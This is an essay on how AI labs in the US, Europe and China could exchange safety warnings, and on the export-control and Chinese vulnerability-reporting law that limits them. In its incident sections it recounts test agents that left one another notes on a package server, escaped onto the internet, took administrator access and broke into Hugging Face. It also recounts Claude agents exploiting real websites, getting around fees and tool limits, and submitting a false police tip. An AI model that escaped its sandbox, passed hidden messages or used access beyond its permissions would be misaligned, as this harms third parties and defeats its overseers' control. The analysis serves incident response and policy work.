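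### Criminals who change provider

If OpenAI closes the accounts of a group that uses its models for fraud or hacking, the group can open new ones with DeepSeek the same day. A warning would describe the group's habits and infrastructure, so DeepSeek could use it to close the group's accounts, and it would reveal little about anyone's model. Rival governments have cooperated in this way before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists cross-border crime among the reasons rivals work together on technology, and cites Chinese-American agreements against money laundering through cryptocurrency.

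A capable criminal group no longer needs an account with an AI provider, because it can download an open-weight model and run it where no provider can see. When Hugging Face investigated its intruder in July, it could not tell whether the attack used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Warnings about criminals would help developers catch those who stay on hosted services, probably the less skilled ones, and fewer of them as open models improve.

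### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes enough dates to show where a warning might have helped. The company was testing how well two models, one a research prototype, could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and meant to keep the agents off the open internet, but let them fetch software through its own Artifactory server.

In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes on that server. By 26 May, some had used it to get online, and a team inside OpenAI had seen signs of both the notes and the internet access. In late June, agents gained administrator rights. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the tests did not need to stop. The server failed on 4 July. Responders found the break-in the next day, took the server offline, and told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July. Cyber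 tests resumed on 7 July.

The agents were online again the next day. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and searched the site for material that would help them solve their test tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one process to having administrator access across several clusters.

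Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on its systems on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left, and it contacted Hugging Face again. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation.

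A cross-border warning would not have prevented any of this. OpenAI, JFrog and Hugging Face were best placed to stop it, and no Chinese developer knew anything they didn't. The useful warning would have been from OpenAI to Hugging Face, whose leaked credentials OpenAI's agents had already used in May. OpenAI did not send one because the people in charge of incident response did not understand what the agents' message board meant. People had noticed parts of the problem weeks before anyone understood it.

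In this case, OpenAI and Hugging Face could identify the source within a day because they were already in contact and could match credentials and server names. Had the agents escaped from a Chinese lab, that lab would have had to call an American company and admit it. Hugging Face would have seen an unexplained attack by thousands of automated actions leading back to a server in China, and might easily have mistaken it for espionage. With a known contact at each lab, the companies could settle such a question in hours without disclosing a flaw. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes a similar argument for the government channel. In Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, he says the two sides need only acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities", without first establishing strategic trust.

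The only Chinese contribution to the response was Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face ran on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. An American company under attack therefore depended on a Chinese model working properly, and would have wanted to hear quickly about any serious flaw in it.

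Other labs benefited only after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its test records two days later, and within a day it had found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. In the tests, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

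This is the strongest evidence that one lab's disclosure can help another, and it came from a public post that any Chinese lab could read. A private warning on 6 July might have started the search two weeks sooner, but the search would still have missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found it only in August because its first search had skipped some of the records. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. A smaller developer, Chinese or not, might struggle to search on that scale.

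### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder incidents. These included Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real site, bypassing a token or fee that protected some data, and using link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

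The case that drew the most attention happened on 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

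A warning to a Chinese developer would have made no difference in Philadelphia. It might have helped the developer avoid a similar mistake, because inventing tasks on live web pages is an obvious way to train or test an agent. The fix also takes little effort, since the developer can use copies of the pages or stop the agent from submitting anything. But Anthropic published its report two days after it told the police. A private warning could only have saved other labs the time between Anthropic's discovery and that report, and most of the delay had passed before the discovery.

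A private channel could offer more detail. Anthropic left out the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and says it described each case less fully as a result. Another lab would want the missing details of how the test was set up, what the model had been told and which control failed, but it would not need to know which government website is vulnerable. An American lab could send a Chinese one the details of the test and leave out the website, although someone would have to edit the warning carefully while the matter was still urgent.

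### Dangerous capabilities and the risk of helping a rival

Suppose an American lab finds in testing that its new model can take over a well-defended network by itself. Developers a few months behind will probably reach the same point and would benefit from knowing beforehand. For developers that publish their weights, the warning is most useful before release. Before or during the two weeks when Zhipu held back GLM-5.3, a lab that had already seen a similar jump in hacking ability could have told the company what to test for.

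The warning would also have shown Zhipu what its rivals could do. This is the main objection to sharing safety knowledge with a competitor. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of such cooperation: it may advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give someone an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a back door in a shared tool.

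Safety work can also improve capability. Training models on human feedback made them both safer and more useful. The instruction to "think step by step", a way of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, turned out to improve performance on many tasks, and developers built it into products. Similarly, a warning that explains how testers got a model to show a dangerous capability could teach the recipient to do the same. Even a good test for the capability gives a rival a score to work towards.

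Bucknall and colleagues apply the four risks to four areas of technical work. They judge that methods for verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, are easier to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. The protocols include common standards for AI incidents, with an agreed definition of an incident and rules on who should be told what. Agreeing on these standards reveals little, because it mostly means writing down what both sides already know.

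The paper deals with research and standards, where people have months to decide what to disclose, and it deliberately leaves aside the benefits of cooperation. Its reasoning suggests that some urgent warnings are safer to share than others. The name of a poisoned file or a criminal group's server helps no one build a better model. Neither does a plain account of how an agent got out of its test environment, provided the sender leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed. Working attacks and methods for drawing out dangerous abilities are much riskier to share. A sender can reduce the risk by describing an attack without giving its wording, as Dziemian and colleagues did when they published one-line descriptions of their most widely effective attacks. A competent lab could write its own tests from those descriptions, but a competent attacker could also use them to write new attacks.

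Rivals have shared sensitive safety knowledge before when the sender also stood to gain. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall and colleagues say this happened because both sides wanted fewer accidents and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A warning that a package server lets agents reach the internet meets both conditions fairly well once a fix is out. A working attack on Claude Opus doesn't meet the second, because a recipient that has the attack to test on its own model could also use it on Claude.

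## What do export controls let a Western lab tell a Chinese developer?

The US government itself chose to give the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, but a private lab that wants to send technical information to China must follow the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on exporting goods, software and know-how. These rules leave an American lab fairly free to warn a Chinese developer about attacks and flaws, unless the developer is on the Entity List, as Zhipu is. A lab can send Zhipu plain alerts and anything public, but it would probably need a licence for most technical detail, and the Commerce Department would probably refuse.

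### How the rules treat information

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the EAR. Before sending a warning abroad, a lab has to answer four questions:

1. Does the message contain "technology" or software at all?
2. Is the content already public?
3. Does it match an entry on the Commerce Control List, and does that entry require a licence for China?
4. Who will receive it, and what will they do with it?

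BIS's *Part 772* defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. The information can take any form, including a conversation. The address of an attacker's server isn't necessary for building or running anything, so the rules probably don't cover a message that contains only the address. They are more likely to cover instructions for fixing the vulnerability the attacker used, because those help someone repair software.

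Published information is outside the EAR, whoever receives it. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, information is published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on an open website, in a library or at a conference anyone may attend. A confidential warning does not meet this definition. Every Traffic Light Protocol label except TLP:CLEAR limits who may see the message, so a warning restricted to make it safe to send stays within export control. Even a message sent to hundreds of response teams is not published if those teams may not post it.

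Technology that is neither public nor on the Commerce Control List still falls under the EAR, in a residual class called EAR99. Sending EAR99 material to an ordinary Chinese company usually requires no licence, unless the sender knows of a forbidden use such as military intelligence. Sending it to a company on the Entity List can require one.

The EAR also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a release has to reveal the technology itself, so a brief look at equipment may not count. It adds that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. When Concordia AI's delegation visited OpenAI in San Francisco in October, export controls limited what its hosts could explain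 just as they would have in a letter to Beijing.

### Zhipu's place on the Entity List

Commerce added Zhipu and nine related companies to the list on 16 January 2025. It said in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, that the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" through advanced AI research, but offered no evidence in the notice. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not do its business much harm (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*).

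Anyone sending these companies an item subject to the EAR, including an EAR99 item, needs a licence, and officials start from a presumption that they will refuse it. The EAR has licence exceptions that let exporters skip the application in routine cases, but the Entity List section, as PocketLaw reproduces it, bars their use unless the company's own entry allows them. Zhipu's entry doesn't allow any.

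The January 2025 notice names none of the other eight companies that SemiAnalysis counted as China's leading developers. Commerce amends the list often, so a lab has to look up each recipient before sending anything technical. It may also have to check who owns the recipient. In September 2025 Commerce extended the listings to affiliates of listed companies, then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless Commerce has prolonged the suspension, an unlisted Chinese start-up could come under the rule after that date because of who owns it.

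Going through an intermediary doesn't solve the problem, because BIS counts intermediate recipients and end users among the possible parties to a transaction. If a lab gives technical details to a Beijing non-profit to pass on to Zhipu, Zhipu is still a party. A shared mailing list is worse, because one member on the Entity List makes every technical message a possible unlicensed export. A security community may suspend such a member to avoid the risk, as FIRST did with Huawei in 2019. MLex predicted this kind of harm to cooperation the day after Zhipu's listing took effect, in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025).

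### The exceptions for security work

The US Commerce Department has tried to keep export controls from hindering people who fix software. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control tools for delivering and directing "intrusion software", along with know-how for developing it. Commerce published a draft American version in 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Many commenters said it could cripple legitimate security research. According to the Federal Register (2022), the United States then renegotiated the controls, and the group added exemptions in December 2017. The American rules that include them took effect in March 2022.

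The exemptions cover two activities. "Vulnerability disclosure" means identifying or analysing a flaw with, or reporting it to, whoever is responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) lists response teams, network administrators, bug bounty organisers and software developers among those who may qualify.

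When a lab shares know-how for developing intrusion software with such people for these purposes, the Commerce Control List does not cover it and it is classified as EAR99. Delivery tools stay on the list, but a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) lets a lab send them to non-government recipients in China for the same purposes. Exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw, were never on the list. BIS says a researcher needs no authorisation to send one privately to a foreign vendor.

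ACE doesn't cover Chinese government users or people acting for them. In one of BIS's examples, an American firm plans to train a corporate partner's incident responders in a country in the same group as China. The firm may need a licence if the partner invites government officials to the training. One company complained that exporters would have to check researchers' government ties before talking to them. Commerce accepted that this would sometimes happen but kept the rule, because it didn't want those governments to get the tools through a private contact.

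The guidance doesn't resolve how this limit applies to warnings sent to China. A private developer there isn't a government user merely because the law makes it report flaws to a ministry. But an American sender would know that the information was likely to reach the ministry, and a cautious lawyer would take that into account.

None of these exemptions helps with Zhipu. Exploits and know-how that drops to EAR99 are still subject to the EAR, so Zhipu's Entity List entry covers both. ACE is a licence exception, so it isn't available either. BIS repeatedly cautions in its answers that the Entity List can require a licence where the cyber rules do not.

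The result is awkward for American users of Zhipu's models. Suppose Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in, found a serious flaw in the software Zhipu distributes with the model. It could probably tell Zhipu that the flaw exists. But privately sending Zhipu code that demonstrates the flaw would mean exporting EAR99 software to a company on the Entity List, which requires a licence. To share the code without one, Hugging Face would have to publish it, which would also make it available to attackers.

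The rule for standards work is more promising. A 2024 version of BIS's Entity List rules exempted certain technology and software from the licence requirement when companies released them for "standards-related activity". The rule has since moved to the part of the EAR that sets out what the regulations cover, as the contents list in Lexaris' *Part 734—Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* shows. So Zhipu's engineers could probably help American ones write a common definition of an AI incident or a format for reporting one. But an urgent message about a live attack isn't a standard, even if it's sent in the agreed format.

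### Do AI flaws fit the definitions?

The cyber rules predate warnings between AI labs, and some AI flaws fit them poorly. The EAR defines "vulnerability disclosure" but not "vulnerability". In its FAQs, BIS describes a vulnerability as a weakness in a vendor's software or hardware, which seems broad enough to include a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks.

Intrusion software is, roughly, software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, either to take or alter data or to make a program carry out outside instructions. A jailbreak is usually just text, and the answer it produces isn't data stolen from someone's computer, so the control on hacking know-how probably doesn't cover it and a lab wouldn't need the exemption. An indirect prompt injection is closer to the definition, since it can make an agent hand over its user's files or run an attacker's commands. Even then,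 the attack itself would be EAR99, like other exploits. Only guidance on building more such attacks would need the exemption, and it would qualify if the lab sent it to the agent's developer so they could fix the flaw.

A bigger difficulty is that the exemptions require the recipient to be fixing the flaw or incident. OpenAI's report to JFrog about Artifactory clearly meets this requirement. So does a message telling Moonshot that an attack on Claude also works on Kimi, because Moonshot is responsible for Kimi. But if OpenAI explained how its agents had escaped so that DeepSeek could check its own tests, the explanation would not meet the requirement, because DeepSeek would have no part in resolving OpenAI's incident. A couple of commenters on the 2021 version of the rule asked Commerce to widen the definitions, for instance to cover preventive work like this, and Commerce declined in 2022.

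Commerce's reason was that it thought the new control didn't cover much of what the commenters wanted to share anyway. Its examples were the tactics of malicious actors and the names of products that contain flaws. By the same reasoning, a plain account of how an agent got out of a test environment should need no exemption. This is less clear if the account includes working code or a method for finding similar flaws.

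Results of dangerous-capability tests fit neither definition, because a model that can design a weapon has no flaw in the usual sense and may have caused no incident. Their status depends on whether the message itself contains controlled technology. A test score probably doesn't, but a transcript in which the model explains how to build a controlled hacking tool might. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the definition of technology arguably covers a model's outputs when they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.

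The table applies these rules to the main kinds of warning. The answers are inferences from the regulations and BIS's guidance, neither of which specifically covers AI warnings.

| What the warning contains | Chinese developer not on the Entity List | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that anyone may read | Free | Free |
| Signs of an attack, such as server addresses, attackers' habits or the name of an affected product | Free | Probably free without repair instructions |
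| A private description of a jailbreak | Probably free | Doubtful, since Zhipu could use it to retrain a model |
| Exploit code | Usually free; delivery tools depend on ACE | Licence |
| Know-how for writing exploits | Free if the recipient is fixing the flaw, otherwise licence | Licence |
| Model internals, such as weights, training methods or the design of safeguards | Doubtful | Licence |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Scores probably free; methods and transcripts doubtful | Scores probably free; methods and transcripts probably need a licence |

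Fortunately, the freest content, such as server addresses and the names of poisoned files, is also among the safest to share with a rival.

For anything in the "licence" cells, applying for a licence is a poor solution because it can take weeks or months, and the warning may be useless within days. It would be better for BIS to state in advance, in an advisory opinion, which parts of an AI warning it regards as technology. It has published such opinions on other unclear questions, including three on cloud computing between 2009 and 2014.

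The EAR restricts American labs less when they receive warnings than when they send them. Receiving a warning from Zhipu is not an export, so an American lab can read whatever Zhipu is willing to send. Replying is riskier, because engineers normally confirm a flaw by exchanging details, and an American engineer who explains how the lab's own model fails may be releasing technology to a company on the Entity List.

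### How the June order changed the picture

The Commerce Department can change these answers for a single company overnight. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

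On 26 June Commerce exempted selected partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models the following Tuesday, which Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes as part of "recurring flip-flopping".

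Commerce did this through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad. A lab that exchanged warnings with a Chinese developer could receive one at any time. Because the government keeps the letters secret, the developer might never learn why the warnings had stopped.

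The legal basis for the June letter was weak in places. Commerce cited its power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians. Mayer Brown points out that BIS's three cloud-computing opinions had treated remote use of software as outside the export rules, and that Congress was considering a bill to let BIS control such use. *Harvard Law Review* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the technology behind it, because the user never sees the model's weights or code.

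Commerce might answer that a rival can copy much of a model by distillation, but the essay expresses doubt that this makes access a release. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, and Commerce then withdrew the controls after a new evaluation of the diversion risk. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick doesn't concede that access to a model was never an export.

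This uncertainty affects warnings because the easiest way to show a Chinese developer how an attack works may be to let its engineers try it on an American model in a controlled session. Until June, most lawyers would probably have considered such a session a service outside the EAR, but now a lab would want legal advice first. The rule on military intelligence names the countries it covers, so it also fits a restriction on warnings to China better than it fit a worldwide ban. If Commerce thought a lab's warnings were reaching Chinese military intelligence, it could require a licence for them with a stronger legal basis than it had in June.

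The order seems to have begun with a warning. Amazon reportedly found a way past Fable's safeguards. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

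Amazon and Anthropic belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have agreed to share this kind of finding. If the reports are right, one member's discovery led to another member's products going offline for more than two weeks. That could make labs more guarded even with one another. A lab worried that news of a jailbreak might reach the US government has more reason to worry about sharing it with a Chinese developer.

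### What the November rule limits

The rule Commerce put into force on 19 November 2026 restricts chips and computing rather than messages. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies getting round existing chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence.

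The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance, a measure Commerce uses to rate chips, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors. A joint session to reproduce a jailbreak would need only a small fraction of that. The rule could still weaken the response to a warning. Retraining a large model takes far more computing than testing it, so a Chinese lab short of chips may put off a safety fix to finish its next release.

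The same rule removed the Commerce Control List's only entry for the weights of AI models. Commerce had created the entry in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would not enforce it. Weights may now be EAR99 for most purposes, although it would make no sense to include them in a warning. Rozenshtein regards weights as the clearest case of "technology" in an AI model, so a lab would still need a licence to send unpublished weights to Zhipu.

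### What Europe adds

European labs have somewhat more freedom. Neither the EU nor Britain has a general equivalent of the Entity List. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation and its British counterpart also control listed technology sent electronically, but not information in the public domain. The EU and Britain take their controls on intrusion software from the same Wassenaar text, including the exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Both can require a licence for unlisted items with a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, and Britain has counted China among those countries for this purpose since 2022.

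So Mistral could probably send Zhipu a technical account of a flaw it had found itself, even when OpenAI could not. Mistral couldn't simply forward OpenAI's account, because American technology can remain subject to the EAR when it moves from one foreign country to another. Google DeepMind's researchers in London would have to consider both sets of rules, since their work is likely to mix British and American technology. A community that used a European member to reach Zhipu would need to track where each piece of information came from, which is hard during an incident.

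### Antitrust and liability

Competition law is less of an obstacle. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to break antitrust law, because technical details about threats differ from information about prices or business plans. That reasoning does not depend on the companies' nationality. The antitrust risk is greater if a warning about a dangerous capability leads rivals to agree to delay their products. OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver for its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the exemption that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed would give labs more certainty.

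The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection to a narrower set of exchanges. It shields private companies from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. Congress let the act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it for a limited period, so a lab would first have to check that it is still in force.

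The act's protection isn't limited to American companies, but it excludes foreign powers, which include entities that a foreign government directs and controls. Alibaba probably qualifies for protection, but a state-backed institute such as Shanghai AI Lab might not.

The act also fits computer security better than AI safety. It covers signs of an intrusion and probably a prompt injection that steals files. It doesn't cover a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen, or a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities, because neither threatens a computer. Even when the act applies, treating its protection from lawsuits as permission to export would be unwise.

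## What must a Chinese developer tell its government, and what may it tell foreigners?

An American lab's warning to a Chinese developer is subject to export controls when it is sent and to Chinese law once it arrives. Chinese law also governs what the developer may send back. If the warning describes a vulnerability in the developer's own product, the developer must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not a fix exists. It may not share an unpublished vulnerability with foreigners, except the maker of the affected product. The government wrote these rules for hardware and software in general, and it isn't clear how far they apply to AI models.

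### What the 2021 rules require

The industry ministry issued the vulnerability rules in July 2021 with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The rules took effect on 1 September.

Article 7 of the *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* sets out what providers, the companies that supply a product, must do on "discovering or being informed of" a vulnerability, in Mok's (2021) translation. The provider must check the vulnerability at once, assess how much harm it could do, and alert the supplier if the fault is in someone else's component. Within two days, it must file a report on the industry ministry's information-sharing platform. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the report must include the product's name, model and version, and the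 vulnerability's technical characteristics, harm and reach. The list doesn't include working exploit code, but a good technical description can save a skilled attacker much of the work.

Lawyers don't fully agree on who must file. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, put the two-day duty on providers alone. A legal guide, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), puts it on network operators, the companies that run networks and online services. The text of the provisions supports Duan and Xie, because the article on operators requires them only to verify and fix flaws in their systems. The difference matters little for a company like DeepSeek, which both supplies models and runs a service, except when the flaw is in software that it uses but doesn't supply.

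Anyone who finds a vulnerability in another company's product does not have to report it to the government. The rules encourage them to tell the maker and to report it to any of four official databases. The Ministry of State Security runs one of these, CNNVD, according to *Sleight of hand*, a study by Cary and Del Rosso (2023) for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The ministry is China's main civilian intelligence service, so the rules encourage researchers to send their discoveries to an intelligence agency.

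Article 9 bars a finder from publishing a vulnerability before the maker has a fix. If the finder thinks the public needs to know sooner, it must assess the matter with the maker and report to the industry and police ministries, which decide whether to allow it. The finder also may not publish or supply tools built for attacks. During major national events, it needs police approval to publish any vulnerability.

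The same article forbids finders to give undisclosed vulnerabilities to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. Members of a warning community need to tell one another about flaws in products that none of them makes, and a Chinese member couldn't tell foreign members about such a flaw until it was public. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, thought that the rule "just blocks the cyber-arms trade", since researchers can still tell a foreign company about its own product, but this is correct only for ordinary bug reports.

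Zhipu's ledger of flaws in other people's software, *披露账本*, shows how much the ban could cover. Of its entries, 53 are public and 2,383 are not, and Zhipu rates 1,097 of the total as critical or high severity. Zhipu may tell the Linux kernel's maintainers about a flaw in the kernel, wherever they live, but it may not tell OpenAI about the flaw before it is published, even if OpenAI depends on Linux. The ledger doesn't show who has been told about the unpublished flaws. Most of the recent public entries have numbers from CNNVD, State Security's database, but this doesn't prove that Zhipu reported them there, since CNNVD also catalogues flaws already public elsewhere.

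A Chinese developer may be able to tell foreigners more when an attack works on several models. If Moonshot discovers that an attack on Kimi also works on Claude, it can tell Anthropic what the attack does to Claude, because Anthropic is the provider of an affected product. It is less certain whether Moonshot may also describe what the attack does to Kimi. Duan and Xie list the ban among the duties of people who discover, collect and publish vulnerabilities, not those of providers. But a company that tests its own models also discovers vulnerabilities, so a cautious lawyer would assume that the ban applies.

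A provider that refuses to correct a breach, or causes serious harm by it, pays a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $70,000). The person in charge can be fined up to 100,000 yuan. These fines would be too small to matter much to Alibaba or Tencent, but both companies care a good deal about their standing with the ministry.

### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The best-known case under the rules involved Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record events. The Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, maintains it. On 24 November 2021, less than three months after the rules took effect, a member of Alibaba Cloud's security team privately told Apache that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a short piece of text. Apache prepared a fix, and the flaw became public around 9 December. The industry ministry heard about it at about the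 same time, from another organisation.

On 22 December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its information-sharing platform, because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was.

Alibaba had told the maker, Apache, about the flaw, as the rules encourage finders to do. The rules allowed this even though Apache is foreign. Apache, not Alibaba, was the provider of Log4j. The ministry may have relied on Alibaba's obligations as a partner in the platform. It may also have reasoned that Alibaba's own products contained Log4j, which would make Alibaba the provider of a product with a faulty component. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the case that researchers seem to have to report flaws in other companies' code too, but they later write that independent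 researchers have no express duty to report.

Whatever the legal basis for the penalty, a Chinese security team that saw it imposed would probably tell the ministry no later than it tells a foreign software maker. A Western lab should therefore assume that a Chinese partner will report at least what the rules require. The case is also discouraging because Alibaba had given people outside China an early warning of one of the worst software flaws in years, and the ministry penalised it for telling them first.

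### What a warning from abroad would set off

Article 7 covers a provider that has been "informed of" a flaw, so the source of the information doesn't matter. If OpenAI tells Moonshot in confidence about a bug in the software that Moonshot distributes with Kimi, Moonshot must report the bug within two days. Other kinds of warning have different consequences, and the rules are ambiguous about several of them. The table gives the most likely reading.

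| What the foreign lab describes | Must the Chinese developer report it? | Whom abroad may the developer tell before publication? |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in software the developer supplies | Yes, within two days | The maker of the faulty component; others doubtful |
| A jailbreak of the developer's own model | Unclear; yes if it makes a public service produce unlawful content | Makers of other models on which it works |
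| A flaw that affects only the foreign lab's model | No, though the rules encourage it | That lab |
| A flaw in software the developer only uses | Not by the text, but Log4j suggests that the ministry expects it | The software's maker |
| A criminal group's accounts or servers | Yes, once the developer finds illegal use of its own AI service | No specific ban, but data law limits sharing users' details |
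| An agent's escape during a test | Only if the developer then finds a reportable incident or vulnerability of its own | No specific ban on a general account |
| A dangerous capability | No specific duty | No specific ban, but secrecy law may apply |

How much a report to the ministry could harm the foreign lab that sent the warning depends on what the report describes. A bug found only in Kimi's software mainly exposes people who run Kimi, many of them in China. It also exposes American companies that build on Kimi, but not the sender's own products. If an attack also works on Claude, Moonshot's report would only have to name Kimi, but the technical description could be enough for a reader to attack Claude before Anthropic had fixed it. An American lab could reduce this risk by fixing its own model before warning Moonshot, but that would delay the warning.

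### Is a jailbreak a "network product vulnerability"?

A model that people can download is software, so it fits the ordinary meaning of a network product. It is less clear whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, because the 2021 rules don't define the word. A 2020 Chinese national standard defines a vulnerability as, roughly, a defect or weak point in a network product or service that someone might exploit, and a jailbreak fits that definition well enough.

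NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the definition used by CVE, the international numbering system for software flaws. It recommends assigning CVE numbers to the frameworks and applications around a model instead. China doesn't have to follow CVE practice, but the practical objection to treating each model weakness as a vulnerability applies there too. A developer that runs automated attacks on its own model may find thousands of working prompts in a week. Filing each one within two days would take a great deal of work, and the ministry would learn very little.

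Chinese officials have begun to build places to record AI flaws without publicly settling the question. CNNVD issued a bulletin on 2 April 2026 about a surge of AI-related vulnerabilities in late March, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). That month it also opened a national AI vulnerability database, AIVD, and in September it named the first companies that would support the database. One of them, the security firm Venustech, says in a statement in Sina's *启明星辰入选国家人工智能安全漏洞库首批技术支撑单位* (2026) that its work includes submitting and verifying vulnerabilities and helping with emergencies.

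The industry ministry also has a vulnerability database for AI products, which it promised at a press conference on 26 August to build up and use well (卢 and 代, 2026, *工信部：建好用好人工智能产品安全漏洞库*). So the two ministries are competing for reports of AI flaws, much as they already do for ordinary ones. The industry ministry's phrase "AI products" suggests that it thinks its 2021 rules cover AI. But neither announcement requires developers to report jailbreaks.

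In January CAICT, a think tank that helps oversee the ministry's platform, acknowledged in its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), that traditional management mechanisms are hard to adapt to AI. For now, the safest guess is that a bug in the code that serves a model certainly counts, a prompt injection that makes an agent hand over files probably counts, and a prompt that merely gets a model to write something forbidden probably doesn't. The last can fall under other laws.

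### Where the reports go

Most of what outsiders know about the reporting system comes from Cary and Del Rosso. They used the databases' own websites, membership lists, procurement notices, the handbook for companies that support CNNVD, and the 2020 annual report of CNCERT/CC, China's national emergency response centre. They could not access the ministry's platform, which is open only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m.

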